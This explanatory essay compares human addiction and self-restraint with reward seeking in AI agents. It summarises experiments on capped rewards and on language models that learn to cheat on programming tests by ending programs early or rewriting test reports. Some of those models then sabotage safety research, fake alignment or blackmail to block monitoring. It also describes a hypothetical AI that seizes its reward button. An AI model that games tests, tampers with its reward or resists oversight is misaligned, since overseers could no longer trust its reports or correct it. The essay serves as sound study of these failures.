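Byrnes also thinks the agent could come to like the demon and want its editing to continue. People occasionally want something similar, as when someone takes a course hoping to acquire better taste. He suspects that developers would need tools for reading the agent's concepts to produce such a desire reliably.

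The agent that plans as if its goals will never change accepts correction without any special desire for it. For the same reason, it does nothing to guard its reward function against accidents. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between this agent and the one that defends its reward function depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than the user's ability to make changes.

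Everitt and colleagues' agent that guesses what the user wants comes closest to telling good advice from a drug, because it learns from corrections it trusts and ignores the rest. But its designer must specify in advance how the user's corrections relate to what the user wants. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may ignore a correction it ought to accept. The agent may also go too far to find out what the user wants, and they give the example of one that forcefully interrogates its user.

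## Many innate drives and a single reward number

Hibbard avoids methamphetamine because he foresees that he could lose his wife and his health. A common objection to using people like him as evidence about AI is that people have many drives, which compete and fade once satisfied, while developers train an AI on a single reward number that is always worth raising. If those drives explain human restraint, then that restraint is poor evidence about how an agent without them would behave.

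Having many drives is too weak an objection by itself, because a single reward number can combine many rewards. The rubbish robot's designers could give it 10 points for a can, 5 for recharging on time and 2 for keeping quiet during meetings, and the learning program would still receive one total. Any real difference must come from some other feature of human drives. They might weaken as people satisfy them, run on separate circuits so that no single drug can reach them all, or leave people attached to a wider variety of things.

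### How a need stops paying

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) propose that a body's many needs produce a single reward. The body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar near a preferred level, the *set point*. Keramati and Gutkin combine the distances of all these variables from their set points into one number, which they call the drive, and define reward as the fall in that number.

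In a simple version with one need, the drive is the squared distance from the set point:

reward = (distance before)² − (distance after)²

Someone who is four meals short of the set point starts with a drive of 16. The first meal lowers the drive to 9, which gives a reward of 7. The next three meals give rewards of 5, 3 and 1. A fifth meal overshoots the set point and gives a reward of −1.

The theory also explains how something could keep producing the same reward. The brain estimates a meal's effect from its taste and calculates the reward from that estimate, but the body changes only by what it absorbs. Saccharin, for example, tastes like food but has no calories. If a drug imitated the taste of a meal perfectly but provided no nutrition, the first dose would produce a reward of 7, the person would still be four meals short, and the second dose would produce 7 again.

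| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real meals** | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 15 |
| **False meals, body still four short** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 35 |
| **False meals after four real ones** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| **A drug that adds 7 directly to the reward** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 35 |

The third row shows that satiation gives some protection even against a fake meal. A well-fed person would find it slightly unpleasant, because the brain would calculate that the body had overshot its set point. A drug that acted after this calculation would produce the same reward whether the person was starving or full.

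Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment that supports separating taste from nourishment. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouths of one group and straight into the stomachs of the other. The first group learned to peck the yellow key and slowed down as their thirst eased. The second group never learned to peck it, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. In related tests, animals stopped seeking water after receiving the same total amount, whether it went to the mouth or the stomach.

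For the reward to stay at 7, the brain must also never learn how little the false meal does. Even then, the false meal is milder than the drug modelled in *Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (2004), because that drug adds a burst of dopamine that learning cannot cancel.

### When needs compete

Satiation alone does not make drives compete. If the brain simply added the squared distances for food and water, a meal would bring a reward of 7 however thirsty the person was. In practice, a severe need tends to reduce interest in everything else, and Keramati and Gutkin note that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. They reproduce this with a more general formula, one case of which is

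drive = √(food distance⁴ + water distance⁴)

With no thirst, this gives the same rewards as before. If the person is also four units short of water, the first meal gives a reward of only about 4.3, and if they are eight units short, about 1.3.

Thirst would reduce the reward from a false meal in the same way, since the brain uses the same formula for both. But neither thirst nor satiation would reduce the reward from a drug that added 7 directly to the result. Likewise, extra sources of points would not stop the robot from overwriting the cell that holds their sum.

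Diminishing rewards also discourage gambling. For someone four meals short, one certain meal is worth 7, while a coin toss between two meals and none is worth 6 on average. A robot that earns ten points for every can would be indifferent between the equivalent options. Avoiding gambles might make an agent with satiable drives less likely to attempt something drastic, such as seizing a building to secure its supply of cans.

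People become addicted even though their drives can be satisfied, and one explanation is that drugs move the set point. Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine Addiction as a Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning Disorder*, propose that a dose of cocaine quickly corrects a departure from the set point, while prolonged use slowly shifts the set point itself. If the shift turned a shortfall of four units into six, the first dose would bring a reward of 11 instead of 7, and the user would need six doses instead of four to feel satisfied. Drug use would therefore escalate even though each session still ended in satiety.

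Researchers still disagree about what causes drug use to escalate. *Incentive Salience, not Psychomotor Sensitization or Tolerance, Drives Escalation of Cocaine Self-Administration*, a study of rats, attributes escalation to the growing pull of the drug and its cues. This explanation is closer to Robinson and Berridge's theory.

### Whether the brain has one reward signal

The brain might still differ from the robot by never adding its rewards together. Dopamine looks like a shared signal, since it responds to several kinds of reward. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the homeostatic theory to dopamine responses that depend on both the taste of salt and the body's need for it. But the paper also says that learning signals are distributed throughout the brain and that bodily needs affect a wide range of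 circuits. Schultz's list of reward signals in several regions also suggests that these signals are distributed.

A person choosing between a meal and a nap must compare them, so the brain may put options on a common scale when choosing. It need not use the same scale when learning. Bodily needs could also affect both learning and choice. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to cover how the body's state changes values the brain has already learned, as when hunger makes a familiar restaurant more appealing.

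The evidence therefore suggests that people have several reward signals that are only partly separate. Part of the objection still holds, because a drug that takes over one signal may leave others working, and a person could still learn from those to value food or company. A developer could copy this arrangement by keeping the robot's rewards in separate memory cells, though a robot that could overwrite one cell could probably overwrite the rest.

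### A capped reward that an agent can refill

Satiation is easier to copy in artificial agents. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* belongs to a line of research that trains agents on rewards that satiate. Some researchers expect such rewards to be safer, because an agent gains little by pursuing them to extremes. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a reward with a firm upper limit would still work once the agent could satisfy its own needs directly.

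In the main task, an agent in a small grid had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal to earn up to 1 point. It also had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with every step, and the agent earned extra reward whenever D, the sum of the squares of the three needs, fell. In some training runs, the agent could also take an action that reset all three needs to zero.

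At the start, D is 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, so an immediate reset pays 0.75. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves them, another reset ten steps later pays about 0.012, which only makes up for what the growing needs have cost in the meantime. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards from needs add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75

Discounting cannot raise this limit. An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn at most 0.75, however often it resets its needs.

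Reaching the goal is worth much more. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and on each found a route that used the reset once or twice, then reached the goal and earned a reward of at least 1.462. An agent that maximised its reward would tamper briefly and then complete the task. The agents in the experiment, which learned by PPO, did not do this. With the reset available, 2 of 80 runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20.

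Metoyer also varied the penalty for each reset. The table covers runs on the main task in which needs grew by 1/160 per step and a standard setting rescaled each batch of updates.

| Reward and reset | Runs that learned the task | Typical share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| **Task reward only** | 11 of 20 | – |
| **Needs, no reset** | 20 of 20 | – |
| **Needs, free reset** | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
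| **Needs, reset costs 0.01** | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| **Needs, reset costs 0.1** | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| **Needs, reset costs 1** | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

The artificial needs helped the agent learn when it had to satisfy them through the task. When it could reset them without a penalty, it did worse than it did with no needs. A reset penalty of 0.1, which was small compared with the reward for reaching the goal, prevented this. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed with that penalty.

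Unlike Olds's rats, these agents chose almost at random, and in two of the four main settings they used the reset less often than the one time in seven expected by chance. They usually picked up the key but rarely opened the door. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting almost at random will hit the reset often enough to keep its needs low, so it collects nearly all of the 0.75 without learning anything. The frequent small rewards from resets may then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiment did not test this explanation.

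The timing of access may also matter. The reset was available from the first step of training, much as if a person had access to cocaine from birth. Of the 77 runs that found the goal and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before they declined. The result therefore provides little evidence about an agent that learns the task before it discovers the reset.

Having three needs did not keep the agents balanced either. In some runs without a reset, agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up reduced their need to pick things up. This happened in 18 of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/30 per step and in none when they grew by 1/160. Among the agents whose needs grew fastest, this kept that need fairly low, but the other two stayed near their maximum and the total reward from needs was negative.

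Metoyer's agents had several drives that satiated but did not compete in Keramati and Gutkin's sense. The formula adds the squares, so an unmet need for new views does not make picking up a key any less rewarding. The result therefore leaves open whether competing drives offer protection, and a version with competition would be a fairer test of the human case. The study also used only one learning algorithm and two small tasks, and 9 of its 23 hypotheses failed.

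### An agent with one drive

The extreme case is an agent with a single drive that never satiates. Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) explains how a developer might deliberately produce one, by making a brain-like AI want a person to press a button. The developer would first let the AI learn about the world, then switch off its other drives or make them too weak to outweigh the button's reward. Somebody would then press the button a few times while the AI watched on video, and each press would deliver reward.

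Byrnes thinks a few presses of the button would be enough to make the AI want more, just as one delicious meal can make him plan a return to the restaurant. The developer could then offer presses in exchange for work. In one example, the developer gives the AI $100,000 to invest and promises to press the button, after a year of checks for lawbreaking, if the AI makes $1 billion.

He thinks the plan is terrible because the AI would have reason to seize the button as soon as it could, and to remove anyone who might interfere. Nothing in the design makes the hundredth press less rewarding than the first, and the AI has no friends or hobbies to lose by pressing the button.

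Even so, Byrnes says that this AI wants the button pressed, which is different from wanting reward. Similarly, a hungry person wants food, not the reward that eating brings. The button AI resembles the heroin user who would choose the first syringe because he wants the familiar effects of heroin. So an agent with a single drive is not necessarily a reward-seeker, but it lacks the other attachments that might stop it from going to extremes to get what it wants.

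One reader doubted that the AI would keep wanting the button, since it might come to want something similar instead. Byrnes replied, as he had about the video of a button, that an AI that kept learning would lose interest in any substitute that brought no reward. He accepted that the AI might also build its own button and wire it to its reward channel, in which case it would not lose interest, because that button would bring reward.

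The post quotes an older proposal that amounts to giving such an agent an appetite it can satisfy. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined paying an AI in secret codes that it could not forge. The first code would give it 99 per cent of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second 99 per cent of what was left, and so on. Suppose that cooperating gives the AI at least a 99 per cent chance of the next code, while rebelling gives it at most a 98 per cent chance, and that losing one code ends the supply. Cooperating is then worth at least

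0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01 per cent

of the remaining satisfaction, and rebelling at most 98 per cent. The AI should cooperate, though only just.

Byrnes objects that developers do not know how to give an AI a goal this exact, although he thinks a version of the codes could work with the kind of AI he has in mind. Bostrom noted that the AI might not trust people to keep rewarding it. Even a small doubt would be enough to eliminate such a narrow margin.

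Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies the idea to an AI that mostly wants to help but whose work suffers because it also wants to score well. Giving it the score it wants might free it to do the work properly. Metoyer's results are a reason for caution about making satisfaction easy to get while an agent is still learning a task, but Redwood Research is discussing an AI that already has useful skills and wants to help.

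### Many tasks and one grader

*Physics of RL* gives a reason to expect that varied training makes a language model more likely to seek reward, even if varied drives protect people. Developers train these models on many kinds of task, called environments in reinforcement learning, such as fixing programs, proving theorems and answering customers. A trick for fixing programs may be useless in a proof, but thinking about what the grader will reward could help with both.

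The post divides a model's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about reward and those where it does not. Its expected reward is then

p × s + (1 − p) × l

Here p is how often the model reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it does not. The *skill gap* is s − l. If s is 0.6 and l is 0.5, the skill gap is 0.1, and training increases p.

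Each way of working also has a *learnability*, meaning how fast it improves with practice. When p is tiny, nearly all the practice goes to attempts that ignore reward, so l may catch up with s before reward-seeking can spread. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win by starting with a large enough advantage or by improving quickly enough to gain one.

The last quantity is *transfer*, or how far a change in one environment carries over to others. Attempts that ignore reward may improve only through tricks that work in one environment. But if the habit of reasoning about reward transfers well, training in any environment can strengthen it in all of them.

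The earlier formula for the switch to a better-rewarded behaviour, 1/(2dp), gives a rough estimate of the effect. With p at 0.001 and an advantage d of 0.1, reasoning about reward takes about 5,000 time units to become common. If 100 similar environments all strengthen the same habit and transfer is perfect, it takes only 50. If the local tricks need 200 units to close the gap, reward-seeking becomes common before they do with 100 environments, but not with one.

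In this example, the break-even point is 25 environments. If p were ten times smaller, it would be 250. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in its simulations, where a rarer starting habit needs more diverse training before it takes over. The boundary between habits that take over and those that don't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. A low starting probability matters a lot in Geodesic's single-task models, but it may therefore offer less protection to a model that trains on thousands of tasks.

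The result holds only if reasoning about reward has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the alternatives, and if the AI can work out what the reward is. The calculation also ignores any penalty for long reasoning. The post treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, classifies every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that getting better at the task without thinking about reward doesn't improve performance when the AI does think about it. It calls that last assumption probably unrealistic and warns against taking the details of its mathematical model too seriously.

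No one had tested the model when the post appeared. The author suggests testing it with small language models. Researchers would first use examples to make reasoning about reward more common, then train on one environment at a time and measure how much that reasoning and the skills learned spread to the other environments. Finally, they would train on larger sets of environments and check whether reward-seeking could become dominant even if it started out rarer. Reward-related reasoning has appeared in real training, but that alone doesn't show that the diversity of environments caused it.

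One reader objected to the contrast between general reward-seeking and local tricks because some skills are general but have nothing to do with seeking reward. Arithmetic, reading instructions carefully and working out what a user needs are all useful in many environments. If graders scored work accurately, these habits would also spread from one environment to another, and thinking about the grader might bring no further advantage. Another reader added that general skills take effort to learn, so training might not favour reward-seeking if reward-seeking relied on the local skills anyway.

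Flawed graders would favour reward-seeking, much as the bin sensor that missed clear bottles did. One grader might give long answers higher scores, another might have access to only part of a program, and a third might reward confident claims. A model that works out what each grader is checking can adapt to all three without learning each exploit separately.

Money is a partial human parallel to a single reward number. People earn it through many kinds of work and spend it on many kinds of things, and many come to want it for its own sake. Dopamine may be involved in just as many rewards, yet hardly anyone wants dopamine. The difference may be that people can see money and think about it while they act. A language model cannot see its reward while it writes an answer, but it has read about tests and graders, so a grader may be more like money than dopamine.

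Having many drives probably protects people from addiction because the drives attach them to different things, such as food, friends and children, and a drug threatens several of these at once. Training a model on more tasks may not protect it in the same way. If one grader's approval is the only thing rewarded in every task, more variety could make the model more vulnerable by strengthening its attention to that approval. Adding a separate grader for honesty or kindness would not necessarily help, because the model could learn to predict what that grader rewards as well. It would help if the model came to care about honesty and kindness themselves, because it would then have something to lose by tampering with its reward.

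## Self-image and stated values as protection

Developers already try to make language models care about honesty and kindness by writing down a character for the model, often in a document called a *constitution*, and training the model to match it. Similarly, a man who turns down cocaine at a party may say "I don't do that", and this description of himself seems to be reason enough to refuse. If such self-descriptions help explain human restraint, a trained character might give a model some of the same protection.

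The man's sentence could help him in three ways. It could guide his planning, so that he drops any plan involving cocaine before he compares how rewarding his options are. Breaking his word could also feel bad in itself, whatever the drug does. Finally, the sentence could affect how he interprets a lapse. If he takes the cocaine, he might conclude that he is someone who doesn't take drugs and made a mistake, or that he was a drug user all along. The second conclusion makes him more likely to take another dose, and perhaps to do other things he associates with drug users, such as lying to his wife.

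If self-descriptions work only by limiting what follows a lapse, they do nothing to prevent the first dose.

### Approval reward

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes attributes much of the discomfort of breaking one's word to an innate drive he calls *approval reward*. The drive is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If a friend seems pleased, his brain produces reward, and if she seems upset, the reward is negative. The same response occurs when she is absent and he only imagines what she would think. Byrnes believes this probably happens thousands of times a day, and that it explains why people take pride in following a norm when nobody is watching. The brain circuit he proposes is hypothetical.

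If he is right, approval reward helps to explain how people can learn to avoid a drug they have never tried. Hearsay about cocaine's effects may barely change how the brain values it, but imagined disapproval produces real (negative) reward while the person is only thinking. Suppose a woman imagines taking cocaine, pictures her sister's reaction and receives a reward of −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate for cocaine falls from 0 to −0.6. After ten such thoughts it is

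−6 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ −3.9

This would make her less likely to try the drug, but it would not protect her for long if she did. A single dose with a reward of 50 would raise the estimate to about 1.5.

Approval can also make restraint immediately rewarding. Byrnes gives the example of someone saving for a car, who feels proud of the plan and tells friends about it months before the car arrives. Someone who has given up heroin may feel the same pride after a week. This makes refusing a drug slightly weaker evidence that people don't follow reward, because the refusal is itself rewarding. Approval can also encourage drug use, if the friends whose opinion matters admire people who take drugs.

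The theory would also explain Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants a drug but wishes he didn't. Byrnes thinks an agent without approval reward would normally endorse whatever it wanted, because wanting something helps the agent get it. People mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read their minds, and a craving for heroin usually wouldn't impress them.

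A developer could not give the rubbish robot the same drive by secretly pressing its reward button whenever it followed a rule, because approval reward depends on what a person is thinking and the developer can respond only to what they see. Byrnes expects that the robot would learn to want people to notice it following rules, and could still break them unobserved. He therefore expects reinforcement-learning agents to lack the drive unless programmers deliberately build it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do. He accepts that language models, which have learned from human writing, show some of the behaviour typical of approval reward, but he takes no position on whether it will last as they become more powerful.

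### Ex-smokers who still see themselves as smokers

Studies of people who quit smoking give some idea of how much self-image protects them from relapse. Blondé and Falomir‐Pichastor (2026), in *Self‐discontinuity, smoker and ex‐smoker identity, and smoking relapse*, followed 443 British and American adults who had quit within the previous five years. Four times over a year, participants rated how far they saw themselves as smokers and as ex-smokers, and how far quitting had cut them off from the person they used to be. At the first follow-up, 94 of the 337 people who replied (28 per cent) had smoked again.

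The analysis compares each person's ratings with their own usual level, so fixed differences between people, such as how heavily they once smoked, should not explain the results. When people felt more cut off from their past selves than usual, they tended to see themselves more as smokers, and this was associated with a higher chance of relapse by the next survey. Seeing oneself as an ex-smoker did not similarly protect against relapse. The order of events is unclear, because feeling cut off did not lead to relapse through *later* changes in identity, and if anything, the changes in identity came first.

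Blondé and Falomir‐Pichastor cite a finding by Callaghan and colleagues that former smokers who still called themselves "smokers" were more likely to relapse within a year than those who chose any of four other labels. One of those labels was "smokers trying to quit", so even a modest difference in self-description was associated with less relapse.

However, seeing oneself as a non-smoker does not guarantee abstinence. Tombor, Shahab and colleagues (2015), in *Does non-smoker identity following quitting predict long-term abstinence?*, surveyed 574 people in England who had quit within the past year and found that 80.3 per cent already thought of themselves as non-smokers. Other research puts the risk of relapse in the first year above 50 per cent. If both figures applied to the same hundred people, about 20 would still think of themselves as smokers and more than 50 would relapse, so at least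 30 would relapse despite seeing themselves as non-smokers. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different samples.

Two earlier experiments by Blondé and Falomir‐Pichastor give some evidence that identity affects behaviour. The researchers reassured smokers that quitting would not disrupt their sense of self. The reassurance strengthened ex-smoker identity relative to smoker identity and, through that change, encouraged behaviour related to quitting. But the researchers directly varied only the reassurance, so something else that changed along with identity might have affected the behaviour.

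The wish to remain the same person can also work against addiction. Wohl and colleagues found that people with severe gambling or alcohol problems cut down after reflecting on how these problems had made them different from who they used to be. They could return to an earlier self that didn't have the problem. Blondé and Falomir‐Pichastor's participants had smoked for an average of 15.6 years before quitting, so for many of them the familiar self was a smoker. Self-image may therefore protect people best when it formed before the addiction.

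These studies also leave out people who never start. A lifelong Mormon who has never drunk alcohol has a clear stated commitment not to drink, but his family and friends would probably disapprove if he drank, and few of them would offer him a drink. We can't tell from his abstinence alone whether the commitment guides his plans, makes drinking feel shameful, or simply goes with living among people who don't drink.

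### Reasons and excuses

A sceptic might say that people act for other reasons and then describe themselves to match, and the smoking research is open to this objection. People who are more dependent on tobacco tend to identify more strongly as smokers, so craving could produce both the identity and the relapse. From the third survey onward, Blondé and Falomir‐Pichastor also counted people as relapsed if they had been smoking at the previous survey and still were. A man who started smoking again in March would probably call himself a smoker in March and count as relapsed in July, but his self-image would reflect his smoking rather than cause it.

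Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can train a model to hold certain values and then reward it for breaking them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They wrote constitutions whose rules included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They trained the model on documents about the rules, then on example answers, and finally by rewarding answers that another model judged to follow the constitution.

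In one experiment, the researchers then rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as maths problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to these requests rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60 per cent by then, and by 120 steps they had roughly caught up with the original model. The delay may have had little to do with the rule against harm, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule was about as slow to change.

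A second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks. On one set of new tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The character-trained models learned to cheat as well, despite their rule against gaming evaluations. Using about a quarter of the training to keep rewarding them for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating.

The trained character did affect how the models reasoned. The character-trained models preceded 92 per cent of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. One such argument was that a shiv was just a small weapon. The original model often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary maths problem. An ex-smoker who decides that a cigarette at a wedding doesn't count is making a similar excuse, in that the stated value survives but no longer controls the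 behaviour.

This is good evidence that a stated rule can fail to guide planning once reward favours breaking it. The test was unusually severe, since half of each batch in the first experiment contained the disguised requests and every programming task in the second allowed cheating. Khursheed and colleagues also tested only one fairly small model, and a larger one might follow its rules more reliably.

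### When cheating spreads to other misconduct

Self-descriptions may have more influence on what a model does after it has learned to cheat. The best-known experiment is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research published in November 2025. They trained models on programming tasks with tests the models could pass by cheating, and gave them hints on how. One trick was to end the program before the tests ran. Another was to change the test report to read "passed", which is a form of reward tampering.

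The models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call broad misconduct that results from narrow training *emergent misalignment*. MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The models still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to broader misconduct.

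In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, using 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model looked for misconduct, such as deceiving the user. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed, or frame a colleague to increase its influence.

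They also tried to give the model a lasting belief that cheating was acceptable. Before the reward training, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. Every model in the table learned to cheat.

| Training | Misalignment after learning to cheat |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary prompt** | 0.25 to 0.36 in individual runs |
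| **Prompt describes cheating as acceptable** | About the same as in models that never learned to cheat |
| **Documents approve of cheating, then an ordinary prompt** | 0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs |

Permission in the prompt did not stop the cheating, so the result does not support the claim that stated values keep an agent from pursuing reward. It does fit the idea that self-image affects how far a lapse spreads to other behavior. Jose and Stastny presume that pretraining links cheating with other misconduct, so a model that learns to cheat may come to act like a character who also blackmails people. Cheating implies much less about the model's character when the prompt permits it. Similarly, a poker player who bluffs all evening does not conclude that she is a liar, because the game allows bluffing.

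A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned to misbehave only when its prompt contains the sentence that permits cheating. It would then look well behaved in misconduct tests that leave that sentence out, even if it had drawn no conclusion about itself.

After training on the documents, the model spoke favourably of cheating, held that view when challenged and rated its own cheating more kindly. Yet the models that then learned to cheat scored worse on misalignment than cheating models trained without the documents. The nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and the actual split gave the largest difference, which has a 1/126 (about 0.008) probability of happening by chance. Some of the misconduct, in the blackmail scenario, had appeared before the model learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating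 and misconduct instead of breaking it.

A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it. People may be similar. Someone who has quit smoking can sincerely say that one slip is no disaster and still feel like a failure after smoking a cigarette.

Documents could, however, create a link the model did not already have. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 19,000 documents that described cheating AIs as consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. Once the model had learned to cheat, it reasoned this way about morality more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. Changing the meaning of a familiar kind of misconduct may be harder than giving meaning to an unfamiliar one.

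Even the spread from cheating to other misconduct is inconsistent. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it in four open models. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a later post about a similar experiment, Jose and Stastny report that those models reliably learned to cheat but only sometimes became misaligned in other ways. They add that the Institute's researchers found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

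A trained character may also limit how far bad behavior spreads beyond the training tasks. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, Khursheed and colleagues' character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks unlike those in the training. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more about facts, while the character-trained models barely changed. Their excuses may have helped, because a model that decides a rule does not cover one case can still follow it in others, but the researchers did not test this. However, the training on harmful requests made every model more likely to take harmful actions in simulated workplaces, and monitoring systems caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats on one set of programming tasks.

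### Whether a trained character would last

The hope that a trained character will protect a model often rests on what Anthropic calls the *persona selection model*. On this view, a language model learns to simulate many real and fictional characters during pretraining, and later training selects one of them to be the assistant. Text about the assistant can also influence its behavior. In one experiment, Anthropic trained models on artificial documents in which its assistant, Claude, either often cheated or never did, and found that these could raise or lower the models' own cheating.

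*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay from March 2026, accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument but still expects the approach to fail for superintelligent AI. Pretraining data contains no examples of how a superintelligence behaves, so a model trained to that level with reward would have to extend its character far beyond anything in that data.

The essay illustrates how a character might affect a model's reasoning with the example of a robot trying to make coffee while a baby is in the way. A robot with a friendly character would either not think of kicking the baby aside or reject the idea after considering the result. Large amounts of reward training would change both how the model generates plans and how it chooses between them. The essay compares this to growing up by solving endless programming and maths problems while receiving heroin and electric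 shocks. Few people would choose to develop that way or expect to keep their values if they did, though the essay describes the comparison as imperfect.

Another essay, *how persona training could fail*, raises a different worry, that a model might stay honest only while it gives up little by doing so. In the essay's analogy, an actor spends a week copying a man whose parent is dying, so well that nobody can tell which of them is grieving. When a doctor offers each of them a cure for $100,000, the son pays at once, but the actor refuses because he never cared about the patient.

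One reader of the March essay replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would, like language models, have no superintelligent examples to follow. Another expected that the motives developers strengthen throughout training would mostly persist, with no sudden change when the model became superintelligent. This reader thought the real danger was a character that had only pretended to be good and stopped pretending once it was powerful enough. This danger, which is the actor's problem again, would begin long before superintelligence.

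A more practical approach is to shape models before reward training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reward largely determines what a model does but has much less influence on why, so developers may be able to influence its motives without denying it reward. Geodesic's toy models from July 2026 support this when two motives earn equal reward, because the one that starts out more common stays ahead. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) builds the assistant's identity into pretraining, on the grounds that values added later may be superficial. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained from scratch that differ only in what they read about AI, and concludes that such text can make the finished models more or less aligned.

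Evidence on whether these effects last is mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues, who found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later reward training. They also cite Korbak and colleagues, who found that some effects of early alignment training disappeared, and Baines and colleagues, who could erase such effects with a small amount of conflicting data. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a trained character may last when later training does not reward the opposite behaviour. If so, early shaping would be most useful when the model cannot fool its graders.

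A developer could test whether a model cares about honesty or is only acting as if it does by switching learning off, as in Turner's choice test, and offering the model a higher reward for cheating.

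## Training a language model by reward compared with adult learning

A language model has usually been trained on trillions of words and has practised a character before anyone rewards it for honesty or for cheating. In that respect, it seems more like a person who first encounters cocaine as an adult than one exposed to it in infancy. Whether the comparison holds depends on what each stage of training does.

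### From predicting text to earning reward

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of training for a family of open models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training program adjusted the network's weights to make each actual next token more probable. Training on another 100 billion tokens improved its maths, programming and general knowledge. The developers deliberately included instructions and step-by-step reasoning in this second stage. A shorter stage then taught it to handle long documents.

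The result is a *base model*. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. If a user types "What is the capital of France?", the model may add a second quiz question instead of answering.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "post-training" for everything that follows this large-scale text prediction. Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates good answers to instructions. *Alignment Pretraining* followed the Olmo procedure and used 2.1 million such examples, more than 300,000 of them from a collection of chats. It then used 150,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to adjust the model directly towards the preferred answers.

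Developers can also use such pairs to train a *reward model*, a separate network that scores answers. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until its predictions fit the recorded choices.

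In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes answers and something scores them. The scorer may be a reward model, a program that checks a mathematical result or runs tests on code, or another language model with a checklist. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) compares this last method with others. *What Broke & Why* warns that flattery and padding can fool a model that acts as judge, and that if a program checks a stand-in for the goal, the model being trained will learn to satisfy the stand-in instead.

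### What one rewarded episode does

This last stage changes the network in almost the same way as text prediction does. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, the gradient is the same except that the reward now weights each answer:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of log P(answer)

The gradient is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make an answer more probable. Pretraining uses text written by people and counts every passage equally. Training by reward uses answers the model wrote itself, and a high score makes it more likely to write something similar again.

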